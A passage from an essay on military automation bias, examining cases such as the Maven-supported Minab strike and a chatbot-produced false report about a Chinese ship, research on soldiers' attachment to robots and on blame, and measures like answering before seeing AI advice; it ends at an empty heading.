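Palantir later added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these had already caught some anomalies. Central Command also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence (The Yeshiva World, *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*). The changes include dozens of adjustments to Maven and new public data on where civilians are, according to a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting (72news.ru, *Военные США изменили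 работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*). Some officials and experts still privately think a similar strike is quite likely.

Staff now have better reason to expect Maven to flag stale data. But the new functions can compare a record only with the data they receive. If no source shows that a building has become a school, the software will not give a warning, and the lack of a warning may reassure people more than it did before.

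The changes don't settle what caused the strike. A company might add a warning because its software failed, because users misunderstood it, or because the warning would be useful whoever was at fault.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

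An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that military decision-makers usually treat as reliable (Ynet, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*).

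Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake. The operation did not go ahead. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's request for comment, and no official inquiry is public.

This case is the closest of all to that of the analyst and her chat assistant in the brigade headquarters, because a person asked a chatbot a question, got a wrong answer and passed it on. Keating thinks it looks like a textbook case of automation bias, but notes that CNN's report doesn't say exactly how the analyst in this case reached the conclusion. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot completely, checked its answer badly, or had no time to check it. Intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce reports faster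 (The Indian Express, *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*).

Bad intelligence reports also predate chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that poor officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source.

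The chatbot conversed, which is a humanlike cue, but it is impossible to say whether this mattered, because the analyst might have believed the same answer from a search tool that printed "nuclear components" beside the ship's name. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny (Outlook India, *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*). They didn't say whether this was because the tools seemed human or because younger analysts used them more and had less experience of intelligence work.

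The officers who planned the boarding, by contrast, read a document in the usual format. The officials who stopped the operation discovered only on closer inspection that AI had helped to produce it. Any trust the planners had was therefore probably in the intelligence service and its analysts. The standard report left out the conversation with the AI, including signs that might have made a careful reader suspicious. An organisation can in this way give authority to a machine's mistake without its members knowing that they are relying on a machine.

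### Why these cases can't measure deference

Reporters and inquiries usually learn about a decision because it went badly or nearly did. If another analyst had checked the ship's manifest a day earlier, CNN would probably never have heard of it. Few people would remember an officer who correctly dismissed a false alarm about a truck, and the correct overrides that do become famous are extraordinary. Keating mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false.

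Correct acceptances of AI recommendations attract even less attention. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Even if the Pentagon concluded that deference caused the Minab strike, one known error and the total number of strikes would not be enough to calculate a rate of deference. Researchers would also need to know how many other recommendations were wrong and how many of those staff rejected.

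The outcome of a decision doesn't show why it was made either. Suppose three headquarters each receive 1,000 recommendations from a machine and strike 50 wrong targets.

| Headquarters | Wrong recommendations | Rejected by staff | Wrong targets struck | Why staff approved them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 50 | They assumed the machine knew better |
| B | 100 | 50 | 50 | They checked, but their database had the same error |
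| C | 200 | 150 | 50 | They had no time to check these |

An investigator who examined one wrong strike from each of A, B and C would find that the machine recommended all three and a person approved each one. But only the staff at A deferred to the machine. The staff at B need better data, and those at C need more time or fewer targets. Telling B's staff to trust the machine less would do little good, because they already check its recommendations.

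Real cases usually mix these causes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. This sounds most like headquarters C. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says in the same article that leaders have conflated the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Johnson expected soldiers to similarly mistake a machine's speed for tactical skill, but the leaders Feldstein describes may have been too impressed by their own war plan rather than by a machine.

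Signed approvals can't show whether officers deferred to AI, since they look the same whether or not the officer checked its output. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge whether staff deferred to the machine. An investigator who knows that a building was a school will notice every clue that it was one, and may think staff missed them because they trusted the machine blindly, even though they were working through hundreds of sites and didn't know which one contained the mistake.

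### What records would allow a measurement?

To measure deference, a military would first need to record each analyst's answer before she sees the machine's, as researchers do in experiments. The log should also show which images she opened, how long she looked at them and whether she asked a colleague. These records come closer to measuring deference than counting how often analysts switch to the machine's answer, though an analyst can stare at an image without thinking about it. The log should also include the age of the data, any warnings on the screen, the time available and the threshold commanders had set. An investigator could then compare people who had similar time and data but different beliefs about the machine.

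Someone would also have to find out whether each recommendation was correct, including those that led to no strike. Armed forces often examine a site after attacking it, but have less reason to return to one they left alone. If analysts reject 100 recommendations and nobody checks those sites, nobody will know how many of the rejections were mistakes. Checking a random sample of accepted and rejected recommendations would avoid much of this problem, provided the checkers don't know what the machine or the analyst decided.

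Researchers would need up to about 385 wrong recommendations to estimate, to within five percentage points, how often staff accept wrong advice. If the machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, they would have to check about 3,850 recommendations to find that many. A headquarters could get an answer sooner by planting known errors in an exercise, but people may be more careful when they suspect a test.

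Testing whether humanlike cues matter would take still more data, and staff would have to be randomly assigned to a conversational or a plain version of the same system. If the true difference were about three percentage points, as in the civilian drone task, researchers would need nearly 4,000 disagreements with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, even if all the disagreements were independent.

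## What else follows from treating a machine as a teammate?

Some soldiers grow fond of the robots they work with, but there is little evidence that they take risks to protect them. Experiments suggest that a machine's appearance affects how people blame it, and that working with an AI can make operators feel less responsible. Johnson worries that soldiers who humanise a machine may come to see the enemy as less human, but no study has yet tested this directly.

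None of these effects depends on deference. Bomb-disposal crews have mourned robots that never gave them any advice.

### Why do soldiers name their robots?

In *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. The 22 men and one woman came from every branch of the armed forces, according to Armstrong's University of Washington news article, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. The robots were remote-controlled vehicles with cameras and a mechanical arm, and they looked nothing like people.

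Everyone in the study defined a robot as a tool or a machine, yet many gave theirs a name. One sergeant's team had a robot called Elly, and he would coax it with "C'mon honey" while it took a bomb apart. Another crew, three men who slept in their truck most nights, named their robot Danielle so that the youngest would have "a woman to cuddle with". After a bomb destroyed Danielle, they had to name a new robot. They chose names by vote, usually those of film stars or musicians.

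Some of this was mild, joking grief. An Air Force sergeant told Carpenter that he felt a sense of loss when something happened to a robot, though nothing close to what he felt when a friend was wounded. When a bomb blew up one of his friends' robots, somebody put up a sign at the base, written in the robot's voice, asking its operator, "Why did you kill me?" A Navy chief described feeling angry, a little melancholy, and glad that the bomb had hit the robot and not his team. Armstrong reports that others told Carpenter they had held funerals.

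The crews also had practical reasons to look after a robot. One soldier kept his, called Fido, clean and fully charged because if it failed, he would have to walk up to the bomb himself. Elly's operator said every robot's controls had their own quirks, so losing one he had used for four months meant learning another. An outsider who watched these men wash and guard their robots might overestimate their affection for the machines. One soldier said that if his team felt anything towards their robots, it was mostly anger and frustration, because the robots kept losing radio contact and sometimes spun in circles.

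Some operators thought of the robot more as part of themselves than as a companion. One called it an extension of his hands, and others said they could tell who was driving a robot from the way it moved. Carpenter cites research by Groom and colleagues suggesting that people more readily see a robot as an extension of themselves when it looks less human. A robot with a face and legs might therefore seem less like part of the operator and more like someone else. It isn't clear which kind of robot an operator would be more reluctant to lose.

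The three-factor account of anthropomorphism fits these interviews fairly well. The robots were unpredictable, the crews badly needed to know what the robots would do next, and several men linked the naming to loneliness. Cappuccio and colleagues add a distinction that explains how the same person can call a robot both a tool and a "poor little fella". Explicit anthropomorphism is a stated judgment that a machine has a mind, while implicit anthropomorphism is a quick, habitual response to the machine as if it were alive. One can occur without the other, so an operator may talk soothingly to a robot while knowing that it can't hear him.

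### Do soldiers take risks for a robot?

Carpenter's participants said danger to a robot did not affect their decisions. When she asked Elly's operator directly, he answered "yes and no". He preferred to keep a robot he knew, but he would send it rather than a person in a bomb suit. Another soldier said crews used robots "because they're expendable". A survey of several hundred military robot users, most of them connected with the Army, also found little or no tendency to bond with robots. Most would not hesitate to let a robot be destroyed if that saved a service member's life.

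These are people's accounts of their own behavior, and bomb-disposal crews take pride in keeping emotion out of their work. An operator who waited ten seconds too long before sending in a favourite robot might not have noticed the delay, or might not have wanted to mention it. Carpenter worries that attachment could affect decisions once robots look more like people or animals. That concern is reasonable, but her interviews don't show attachment affecting decisions with the robots in use.

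In an experiment described by the University of South Australia (2019), Mark Billinghurst and researchers at the US Air Force Academy measured how people behaved when they carried out simulated tasks with either a personified robot or a plain one. Teams with the personified robot were 12 percent less likely to put it in danger of destruction. They worked harder to compensate, took more personal risks in the simulation, and achieved about as much overall as the other teams.

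The 12 percent figure is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If teams with the plain robot endangered it on half of all occasions, the other teams may have endangered theirs on 44 percent, or on 38 percent if the university meant percentage points. The university doesn't describe the participants as soldiers, and taking a personal risk in a simulation has no real consequences. Wen, Stewart and colleagues (2018) call their results preliminary in *Band of brothers and bolts*, which seems to report the same project. They conclude that empathy for a robot may affect people's ability to complete a mission. That claim is stronger than the university's account supports, since the teams that protected their robot did about as well as the others.

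There is much less evidence that anyone has risked death for a robot. Cappuccio and colleagues mention "at least one documented case" in which a soldier risked his life to save a robot from enemy fire, but they give no source. They also retell a story from P. W. Singer's book *Wired for War*, in which soldiers asked a workshop to repair their damaged robot without replacing its parts, so they would get the same one back. These soldiers were evidently attached to their robot, but they weren't in danger when they made the request.

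Even a well-documented rescue would be hard to interpret, because fetching robots is part of the job. A team leader told Carpenter that when a robot got stuck or lost its connection, someone might have to go and recover it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that fetching a robot carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, and that without it the team must approach five bombs by hand before a replacement arrives, each with a 1 in 500 risk. Leaving the robot would then carry a risk of about 1 in 100, ten times the risk of fetching it. A soldier with no feelings for the robot could still have a good reason to run out and get it.

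Cappuccio and colleagues illustrate the benefits of humanlike design with Australian military software that uses virtual human characters to give units information during complex operations. Plain text and graphs would have been easier, but the developers chose a humanlike form to make communication feel natural. Attachment may have similar benefits. A crew that feels responsible for its robot will probably keep the batteries charged, and an operator who has spent months with one robot knows its faults. The bond becomes harmful when it leads someone to send a person instead of the robot, which Carpenter's participants said they would not do.

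Attachment to a chat assistant could cause a different problem. Nobody will risk their life to save software that exists in many copies, but the analyst in the brigade headquarters might hesitate to report a mistake by an assistant she likes, or resist switching to a better one. Research on bomb-disposal robots is little evidence either way, because the crews knew how often their robots failed.

### Can a machine take the blame?

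Johnson argues that humanlike machines can shift responsibility away from people. He cites studies that found people are more willing to punish an agent for a moral violation if they think it is intelligent and conscious. If soldiers see a machine this way, he reasons, they may hold it responsible for what the team does and consider themselves less responsible. When it malfunctions, it becomes a convenient scapegoat. Its designers may also seem less responsible, since the decision looks like the machine's own.

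One step in this argument needs more support, because blame isn't a fixed quantity that people must divide up. If two men rob a bank together, each can be fully to blame. Similarly, an investigator can blame the analyst's assistant for calling a fuel tanker a launcher and still blame the analyst for not checking. But he may stop looking once he has found a culprit. An army can't court-martial software, so an investigator who blames only the assistant may spare the officer who gave the analyst four minutes, the official who bought the system and the company that sold it.

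Some of the best-known experiments on blaming robots come from Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), participants read about a dilemma in which either a person or a robot could sacrifice one life to save several. They expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the person, and they blamed a robot that did not make it more than a person who did not.

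A follow-up, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), tested whether a robot's appearance matters. People blamed a human more for acting, which killed one person, than for doing nothing, which let four die. They blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing. This reversal disappeared when the picture showed a humanoid robot. A humanlike appearance can affect what people blame a machine for, not only how much they blame it.

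In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle and his colleagues then asked people to judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI that had to decide whether to bomb a terrorist compound at the risk of killing a child. While 72 percent of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, 51 percent were comfortable doing so about the drone. Those who did judge the machines held them to the same standard as the pilot, and more than 80 percent said the strike should go ahead. But how much they blamed the pilot compared with the machines depended on the decision. Malle's team thinks this is because people are more inclined to see a pilot than a machine as part of a chain of command, which can justify the pilot's actions.

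If that explanation is right, people might excuse a machine presented as a member of the unit on grounds they now reserve for soldiers. This is speculative, and none of these experiments tested Johnson's claim directly. Respondents judged one decision-maker at a time in a written story, so a robot could not reduce the blame on a human partner. The experiment with ranked air-traffic agents involved a team but did not measure how much participants blamed themselves.

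### Can an operator take the machine's blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator could barely control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

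One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made things worse, and they got much of the blame. Elish argues that attention to operators' mistakes in such cases hides the decisions of the people who designed the equipment and organised the work. She doesn't claim that the operators do nothing wrong.

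The analyst could easily end up in this position. She can't see why the assistant labeled the truck a launcher, she didn't choose the deadline, and she may never have learned that the system confuses launchers with fuel tankers in low sun, but her name is on the report. Saying that a human makes every decision will sound reassuring to the public, but it also makes her the obvious person for investigators to blame. Whether blaming her is fair depends on whether she had the time and the means to find the mistake. If she could have rewound the video and chose not to, she deserves some of the blame.

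It is unclear whether humanlike cues make this worse. A machine that seems like a colleague might take some of the blame, as Johnson expects, but one that seems like a junior assistant might leave more of the blame with its apparent supervisor. Elish's cases can't settle the question, because a nuclear plant's control panel doesn't look or sound like a person.

Johnson and Elish could both be right, because operators and investigators judge responsibility at different times. The analyst may feel less responsible while deciding, because the assistant seems to share the decision. Months later, an inquiry may hold her fully responsible. That would be worse than either effect alone, since she would take less care in deciding and still have no protection from blame.

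### Do operators feel less responsible?

An experiment supports part of this scenario. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and attacking risked collateral damage. The cadets worked without support, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint.

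The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. It apparently didn't matter whether the AI recommended attacking or holding back, so the cadets weren't simply looking for an excuse to kill.

But the researchers also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome oneself, indirectly, without asking people, and found that it rose in the morally difficult cases. The cadets' reports may therefore reflect how they thought responsibility ought to be shared, rather than a feeling that the machine had acted in their place. People who take advice from a human expert might say the same, but the experiment had no human adviser for comparison. It also didn't compare a humanlike AI with a plain one, so it can't show that a face or a voice makes operators feel less responsible.

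People who feel less responsible are not necessarily careless. An operator who gives the machine a tenth of the credit and a tenth of the blame may still check its output as thoroughly as before. To find out whether people who feel less responsible also check less, researchers would have to measure both in the same people.

Johnson points out that more capable machines may require more of their operators, because a person has to step in when something happens that the algorithm wasn't trained for. If a system handles 99 cases in 100, the operator has to handle the hardest one. She will be poorly prepared for that case if she has come to see the work as the machine's responsibility. Johnson also fears that if people trust machines too much and give up responsibility for them, the threshold for war could fall. That claim is about governments, so experiments on individual operators provide no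 evidence for it.

### Does humanising the machine dehumanise the enemy?

Johnson starts from the idea that dehumanisation is anthropomorphism in reverse. People place everything they meet on a scale of humanness, and the same psychological factors that move a machine up the scale can move a person down it. People humanise a thing when they want to understand it or want its company, so they would be expected to dehumanise other people when they want neither.

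Johnson thinks power makes this more likely because powerful people depend less on others. He cites a study by Gruenfeld and colleagues in which people in positions of power tended to treat their subordinates as a means to an end. He suggests that soldiers who work with humanlike machines may come to think their machine deserves more protection and care than a human adversary does. The power they gain from the machines, especially against a weaker enemy, may also lead them to dehumanise that enemy and excuse excessive violence.

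Only the first of these depends on soldiers treating a machine as a teammate. The second doesn't require a humanlike machine, since an army with overwhelming artillery could become just as contemptuous of its enemy.

The idea of a reverse process is also open to dispute. Złotowski and colleagues, whom Cappuccio's team cites, reject it in the title of a 2017 paper, *Anthropomorphism Is Not a Reverse Process of Dehumanization*. Johnson's own theory also poses a problem for it. If people see minds in things they urgently need to predict, soldiers should see a mind in the enemy, who is dangerous and hard to predict. But this may not lead to sympathy, since a soldier can think an enemy commander very cunning and still not care whether he suffers.

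Soldiers can come to care more about a machine without caring less about the enemy. Suppose a soldier's concern for an enemy prisoner is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her concern for a new robot is 2. After six months of working with the robot, her concern for it rises to 6. She now cares more about the robot than the prisoner, but her concern for the prisoner has not changed. Johnson's claim that soldiers may value the machine above the enemy could be true in this sense without any dehumanisation.

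He concedes that soldiers in all-human teams also think their comrades deserve more protection than the enemy, so favouring one's own side isn't unique to teams with machines. But he argues that favouring a comrade, who is at least a person, is less troubling than favouring an inanimate object.

The reply is good because it identifies a harm that can occur even if soldiers' view of the enemy never changes. Suppose a robot is checking cars at a roadblock while its crew watches from behind a wall, and a car fails to stop. Soldiers standing in the road might have to fire within seconds to save themselves. Since only the robot is in danger, its crew can wait to find out whether the driver is attacking or has bad brakes. But if they think of the robot as a comrade, they may fire as early as they would to save a person. They would then be killing the driver to protect equipment, even if they thought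 of him as fully human.

Carpenter's interviews give some reason to doubt that crews would do this, since her participants were clear that a robot mattered less than a person. But they were thinking of a teammate, and she did not ask them to weigh a robot against a stranger or an enemy.

Johnson's other counterpoint is evidence that drone pilots often form deep emotional bonds with their targets, and that many suffer lasting mental-health problems like those of soldiers in traditional combat. This runs against the expectation that people who kill from a great distance through a screen will treat it as a video game.

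This evidence counts against the view that distance alone dehumanises the enemy. It is less relevant to humanlike machines, because it concerns how pilots see their targets, not whether they treat the drone as a teammate. A bond with a target doesn't necessarily protect him, since the pilots who described such bonds may still have carried out the strikes.

Drone crews may also be a poor guide to newer systems. A crew that watches a man for days sees him eat, work and play with his children, which probably helps explain the bond. An officer who receives the man's name and a score from a computer, and has 20 seconds to approve a strike, sees none of this. Johnson acknowledges that processing people algorithmically may dehumanise them even when nobody anthropomorphises the machine. If so, showing the officer more of the man's life might help protect him, but a plainer software interface would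 not.

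## What reduces unwarranted deference?

People follow wrong advice less often if they commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's. But this also seems to make them reject some right advice, so in experiments it has barely changed how often they are right overall. Measures that help people notice when the machine is likely to be wrong look more promising. International texts urge armed forces to reduce automation bias but don't require any particular measure.

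Most of the evidence in this section comes from online workers, students and medical or veterinary specialists, not soldiers.

A good intervention helps people reject wrong advice without making them reject right advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts four outcomes, since a person can follow or override the machine both when it is right and when it is wrong. If a headquarters counted only how many wrong answers its analysts overrode, analysts who ignored the machine entirely would get a perfect score.

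Measures that reduce deference can also make people reject right advice, which is usually more common than wrong advice. If a machine is right nine times in ten, a measure that makes people reject an extra 1 percent of its right answers must also make them reject an extra 9 percent of its wrong ones to keep accuracy the same. A commander may still accept lower accuracy if bombing a civilian tanker would be worse than letting a launcher escape.

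People also follow wrong advice for different reasons. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't look at readily available evidence against the machine's advice, from strong automation bias, in which they know of such evidence and follow the advice anyway. An analyst who never rewinds the video needs a reason to look. One who measures the truck's wheels, finds that they don't fit a launcher and still reports a launcher needs more confidence in her own reading or less fear of contradicting the system.

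### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before they accept a machine's answer. In one version, people answered alone and could change their answer after seeing the advice. In another, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with versions that showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

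The 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

| Result | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 64% | 48% |

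Cognitive forcing reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 0.36 standard deviations, a small to medium effect, and increased how often they found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong by 0.66 standard deviations. Even so, people with no AI did much better on the questions where the AI was wrong.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also made less use of correct advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and people's accuracy on those was 19 points higher with cognitive forcing. On the other questions, the averages in the table imply that accuracy fell about 5 points, from roughly 72 percent when people saw the advice immediately to 67 percent with cognitive forcing. Some of the loss may come from people who never clicked the button. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show which is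 best.

Users rated the cognitive forcing versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) and liked and trusted them slightly less, though the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. If an army let users choose the version they preferred, they might therefore choose the one that makes them miss more errors.

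The case for answering before seeing the AI's advice is stronger under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave 316 online workers logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, and otherwise a wrong or second-best one. Some participants had a timer, with a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Among them, those who saw the advice at once followed wrong or second-best recommendations 59 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for those who answered first. Without the timer, the figures were 41 and 36 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on pathology images, also found slightly more reliance on AI advice under time pressure (0.55 against 0.49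 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Under time pressure, answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and people scored about the same. The extra 14 seconds matter little for one truck, but a headquarters reviewing hundreds of sites would get through about a quarter fewer in the same time.

Some people may not need to answer first. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they followed bad recommendations. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised scores from 55 to 70 percent in the half that followed bad recommendations more often, but mostly just slowed down the other half. People who followed bad recommendations early in the session also tended to do so later, so a unit might be able to find out in training which analysts need to answer first.

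Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Three cognitive forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

Experts who answer before seeing an AI's advice may hold on to their answers too firmly. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight made their own diagnosis first. Those eight changed their diagnosis only 5 percent of the time when the AI's answer differed. They took about as long as the others but rated the AI as less useful.

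On findings where experts seldom disagree, the radiologists who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 versus 62 percent) and less accurate when it was right (94 versus 96 percent). If these differences are real, answering first would improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. There were so few radiologists that both differences could be due to chance.

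Participants in the drone task also gave their own answer first, yet they reversed most of their identifications when the machine gave a different one. Answering first therefore doesn't make people independent by itself. The radiologists had years of experience and could look at the X-ray again, while the drone participants had only their memory of a briefly shown image. Answering first probably helps most when people can recheck the evidence.

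It also helps to record how sure people were of their answers. In the first experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people who gave way to the robot started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who stood by their answer. Those who gave way were no surer afterwards. If the analyst switches to "launcher" and reports it without saying how sure she is, the commander won't know that she is close to guessing.

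### What should the screen show?

A machine's stated confidence is useful if it is lower when the machine is more likely to be wrong. Suppose two assistants each identify 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. One always states 90 percent confidence, so an analyst cannot tell which answers to check. The other accurately states 99 percent confidence for 800 vehicles and 54 percent for the remaining 200. It will get 8 of the 800 wrong and 92 of the 200, so an analyst who checks only those 200 would review 92 of its 100 errors.

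Displaying an AI's confidence has had mixed results. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that it can help people calibrate their trust. But Buçinca and colleagues tested one version that displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and people did no better with it than with an explanation alone.

A warning label can also have more influence than the number beside it. The radiologists' AI gave a percentage for every finding and added a red triangle at 60 percent or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20 percent of the findings it scored between 55 and 59 percent, but 48 percent of those it scored between 60 and 65. A few points of confidence can't justify such a jump, so the triangle probably caused most of it. Among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the output, the rise was smaller, from 25 to 40 percent.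 A map that marks a truck in red above some confidence threshold could influence an analyst in the same way.

Test records should show accuracy separately for each condition. The submarine aid was 50 percent accurate overall, but its errors depended on the weather, so the overall figure would not have helped anyone decide which answers to accept. A bare assurance that a system is well tested may be worse, since the West Point cadets relied on such an assurance even though it had no bearing on accuracy.

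Explanations and sources help when checking them takes less work than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only under that condition. If the assistant draws a line between the truck's wheels and states the distance in metres, the analyst can check it in seconds. If it writes a paragraph about heat signatures, she may have to redo the analysis to find a mistake. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which clickable sources influenced how much people trusted an AI. Links could reassure people who never open them.

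Explanations can also make people trust a machine that doesn't deserve it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable, but often don't make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple may reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Getting people to put more effort into verifying the output looked more effective. The review excluded conference papers, so it left out the alien puzzles and the X-ray experiment.

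Asking people to reflect on an explanation may make it more useful. *First Impressions* cites a study by Li and colleagues in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made people's predictions about diabetes more accurate.

### Should designers remove humanlike cues?

Removing humanlike cues would probably reduce deference only slightly, since they added about three percentage points to reversals in the drone task. Designers should check whether each cue changes when the machine is likely to be wrong. In the submarine experiment, students who heard a questioning tone that marked doubtful answers became much better at telling good advice from bad. Removing a name, a rank or a remark like "I'm glad we agree" would not deprive the analyst of useful information, because these cues don't indicate when the machine is likely to be wrong.

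Carter and colleagues describe another informative cue, a cartoon figure that shrugged when a partly automated car was uncertain. People who saw it calibrated their trust better and responded faster than people who did not. The benefit probably came from the warning rather than the figure's human shape.

Conversation is a harder design problem. It lets the analyst ask which feature of the truck the assistant relied on, but a conversational model may also echo what she types. Designers could keep the follow-up questions and prevent the echo by having her log her first answer where the assistant can't read it. Its agreement would then be better evidence that she is right.

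### Training people to reject wrong advice

Experience with a machine may also weaken the effect of its appearance. In a study that Carter and colleagues cite, novices trusted robots more when the robots moved their heads like people, but the difference disappeared once they better understood what the robots could do.

Training should include cases where the AI is wrong, because people who see only correct advice get no practice in rejecting wrong advice. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

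Choosing how many AI errors to include in a training exercise is hard. If the real system is wrong about 1 vehicle in 50, an exercise with 100 vehicles would contain about two errors, too few to learn from. If instructors make it fail on 30 of them, trainees may reject too much good advice later. Instructors could reduce this risk by telling trainees that errors are unusually common in the exercise and by using the kinds of errors the real system makes. For example, if the system mistakes tankers for launchers in low sun, the added errors should also involve tankers in low sun, so that trainees learn when to doubt it.

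In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt argue that operators should learn about the machine's limits and about their own tendency to take more risks with equipment that seems safe. They also want armed forces to monitor both operators and machines, and to introduce new systems in stages. Two of the three were serving officers, but their argument draws on road and aviation safety rather than trials of military AI.

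Their main cautionary example is the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing added software that made the aircraft fly like an older model, which spared airlines a costly retraining of pilots. Wrong sensor readings then caused the software to put two aircraft into repeated dives, and both crashed. Operators can hardly be ready for a system to fail without being taught what it does.

Christianson and colleagues also expect that using AI early in training will give operators confidence in it. But if the AI always works in exercises, operators may not learn when not to trust it.

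Instructors should probably let trainees learn to check the machine before adding a time limit. In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked under a time limit kept working fast after the researchers removed it.

Some analysts will also need practice in speaking up. A lieutenant could rehearse telling a major, "I disagree with the system, and this is what I saw." The major could rehearse asking what the lieutenant saw instead of quoting the system's accuracy. The case for this training rests on an analogy with airline crews and their reasons for staying silent. An army that tried it would need to check whether trainees objected more often specifically when the system was wrong, or regardless of whether it was right.

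### An assigned challenger

A headquarters can assign someone to look for evidence against each identification. That person would have less reason to fear standing out, because disagreeing would be their job. But a second person added little in the simulated flights, where both crew members had the same automated aid. The person assigned to disagree should therefore work without the assistant, at least until they have given their own answer.

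Suppose the assistant identifies 900 of 1,000 vehicles correctly and the challenger 800, with independent errors and only two possible answers. They will disagree on 260 vehicles, and the assistant will be wrong on 80 of those. If the headquarters re-examined those 260 vehicles, it would cover 80 of the assistant's 100 errors. If the challenger saw the assistant's answers first and adopted them in half of these cases, only 130 disagreements would remain, including only 40 of the errors.

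The challenger also needs a separate source of information, such as a radar track, a patrol's report or an older satellite image, so that he is less likely to make the same errors as the assistant.

The X-ray experiment gives some evidence that answering before seeing the AI's answer keeps people's opinions more independent. Radiologists who answered first agreed with one another slightly less than those who saw the AI's answers from the start (0.49 against 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A headquarters could therefore send every unresolved disagreement to a second person automatically.

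### What do the rules require?

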